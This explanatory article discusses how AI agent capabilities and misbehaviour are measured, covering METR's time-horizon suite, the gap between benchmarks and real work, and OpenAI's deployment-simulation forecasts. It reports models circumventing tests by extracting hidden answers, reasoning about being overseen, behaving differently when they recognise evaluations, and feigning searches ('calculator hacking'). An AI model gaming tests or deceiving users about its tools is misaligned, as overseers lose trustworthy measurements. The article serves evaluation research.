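A curve can show where success falls to half only if there are enough tasks on both sides of that point. Of METR's 228 tasks, only five take people 16 hours or more. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to be at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

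Running the same five tasks again would hardly help. If an agent can do half of all such tasks and always fails the others, there is a 19% chance that it can do at least four of five chosen at random. A thousand more attempts at those five would give the same misleading result. METR needs more tasks, and had already described the suite as nearly saturated in its progress report for February (METR, 2026).

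Labeling long tasks takes many hours of human work. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, plus any repeats to replace failed attempts. When METR (2026) introduced the current version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only five of the 31 had measured human times and the rest relied on estimates, so the suite was short of factor labels as well as tasks.

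*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post with published code, estimates how much uncertainty about the time people need for tasks affects METR's time horizons. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, increased the estimated task lengths and raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

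The trend is more reliable than the horizons. If every human time were too short by the same factor, every horizon would be too, and the number of months between doublings wouldn't change. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, the error would grow with task length and could change the doubling time as well. This possible bias hasn't been tested.

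METR suspects an error in the opposite direction from the one caused by ignoring failures, because its contractors know less about each task than a professional who does similar work every day, and so probably take longer. How long a task takes depends on who does it, so a tester should record who did it along with the time.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. One task was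 to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

Tasks like this bring the test suite closer to real research. But a program can't mark them, so METR has to pay experts to judge the results as well as to establish how long the work takes.

### When cheating counts as success

Automatic marking can also go wrong on tasks with a definite answer. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes circumvented the test. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In other tasks, it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

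If METR counts these attempts as failures, its standard practice, the estimated horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. A third way of treating the same runs gives 71 hours. The agent's actions are the same in all three cases, so the estimates differ only because of the task labels.

A tester who wants to predict the agent could avoid choosing between these figures by recording each outcome as "solved", "failed" or "cheated" and fitting the chance of each against task length. This would show whether the agent cheats more on long tasks. An employer would want to know that, and none of the three horizons shows it. METR adds that the rate of cheating can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, so wording belongs among the factors too.

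### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear instructions. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied time horizons to other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential growth but different horizons. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so no single curve could describe an agent's whole operational space.

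OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a comparable measurement from real work, covering research tasks that its staff gave to coding agents.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we fit a logistic curve to the October figures, placing each group at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours. METR's strictest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, was five times as long. The comparison is rough because the human times are estimates and the two organisations define success differently. But it suggests that an induced model fitted to clean test tasks would greatly overestimate success in an ordinary week at OpenAI.

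Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Task length may explain some of this spread, since monitoring tasks could be shorter. To separate the effects of length and type of work, a tester would need success rates by task length within each type.

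In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data of this kind that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He attributes this to selection, because tests favour tasks that a program can mark. METR similarly calls its own tasks much "cleaner" than real work, and it found that agents did worse on messier ones. So the curve may describe METR's tasks well, and the error comes from applying it to other work.

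Tests on an organisation's own work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them rank highest on Epoch's index of capabilities.

### When a model can recognise a test

A language model may also be able to tell a test from real use, which would let it behave differently in each. Williams and colleagues measured this by giving GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asking whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation. They also looked for *metagaming*, which is written reasoning by a model about how people are overseeing it.

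| Source of the transcripts | Classified as an evaluation | Contained metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations replayed for testing | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for exploiting flaws in a task | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 1.46% |

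The model relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A model that recognises a test when asked may not act on that knowledge, and the mathematics transcripts contained very little metagaming. But OpenAI states elsewhere that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of some behavioural tests.

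Suppose a chatbot refuses dangerous requests 99% of the time when they look like test questions and 90% of the time when they don't. A tester collects its responses to 10,000 test questions and induces a decision tree from them, which predicts a refusal for every dangerous request. The tree is wrong 1% of the time on new test questions but 10% of the time in real use, where requests don't look like tests. It has no branch for this difference because every question used to build it looked like a test.

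To expose the mistake, the tester needs a diagnostic set in which the style of a request varies independently of its content. They could rewrite some real requests as exam questions and some exam questions as ordinary messages, then see which answers change.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid most signs of a test by using real conversations as probes. Their method, *deployment simulation*, estimates how often a new model will misbehave before the company releases it:

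1. They draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with an earlier model. For each one, they keep the conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. A program searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Another language model, working from fixed instructions, marks each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it marks is the forecast.
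5. After the release, they apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 categories, including sexual content and deceiving users about the use of tools. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, but the forecasts included an improvement to the method made after the release. They applied the method to earlier models retrospectively.

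The forecasts were most useful when behaviour changed. Among categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases where it was compared with OpenAI's existing tests. Those tests, which use prompts chosen because they caused trouble before, were right in seven. Across 60 pairs of category and model, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

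For GPT-5.4, the much simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did almost as well as deployment simulation. Deployment simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Many rates had barely changed, which favours a forecast of no change. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, deployment simulation was more accurate in eight.

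The worst forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Since the model and conversations were both correct, any remaining difference had to come from the replay environment. That environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Accurate forecasts therefore needed matching software around the model as well as realistic messages.

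Deployment simulation measures rates without explaining them, so on its own it is closer to direct testing than to model induction. But each replay is a probe with a recorded output, and a tester could fit a decision tree to the replays to learn which requests lead to calculator hacking. At 35.2 cases per 100,000, collecting 300 examples would take about 850,000 replies. A company with a large chatbot could collect that many, but even its logs would contain too few examples of much rarer failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

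Agents, like drones, are harder to replay because the log doesn't contain the results of commands that only the new model runs. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI's employees worked with coding agents.

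A second model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. The researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past responses from the same tools, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The judge was a language model, so people or better models might still notice differences.

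### What outside testers can get

Privacy limits even OpenAI's use of its logs. The main study covers only users who let the company use their conversations to improve its models, and a program first removed identifying information. The study leaves out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and programs that connect to the models directly. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how the models behave for an engineering firm that uploads its documents. Because the company may train on conversations from the users it does cover, a tester should check that the new model wasn't trained on the sample.

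Outsiders get none of the conversations, since OpenAI releases only overall rates and statistical comparisons. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of anonymised transcripts. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Forecasts based on these replays were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time.

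That is useful for a rough comparison, but people now ask models for things that hardly anyone asked for in 2023, including long tasks with many tools. WildChat is also public, so later models may have trained on it. The graders used the model's private reasoning to judge deception and similar behaviour, and outsiders usually can't read that reasoning. Without it, the average error in those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be chance. All these results come from OpenAI's own models, and WildChat may not predict another company's models equally well.

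Some outside researchers do get access to AI companies. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic has also said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. This access depends on company policy, and Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say where redactions mattered, but readers can't check the reasoning.

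To check an induced model, a tester could make a narrower request. The developer would run the tester's tree on 18,445 random conversations and return only the number of times it agreed with the system. That count would give the tree's fidelity to within one percentage point without revealing any messages. The tester would still have to trust the developer to sample fairly and to include the kinds of user that matter. A department buying the system could require both in the contract, along with an auditor who can inspect the sampling.
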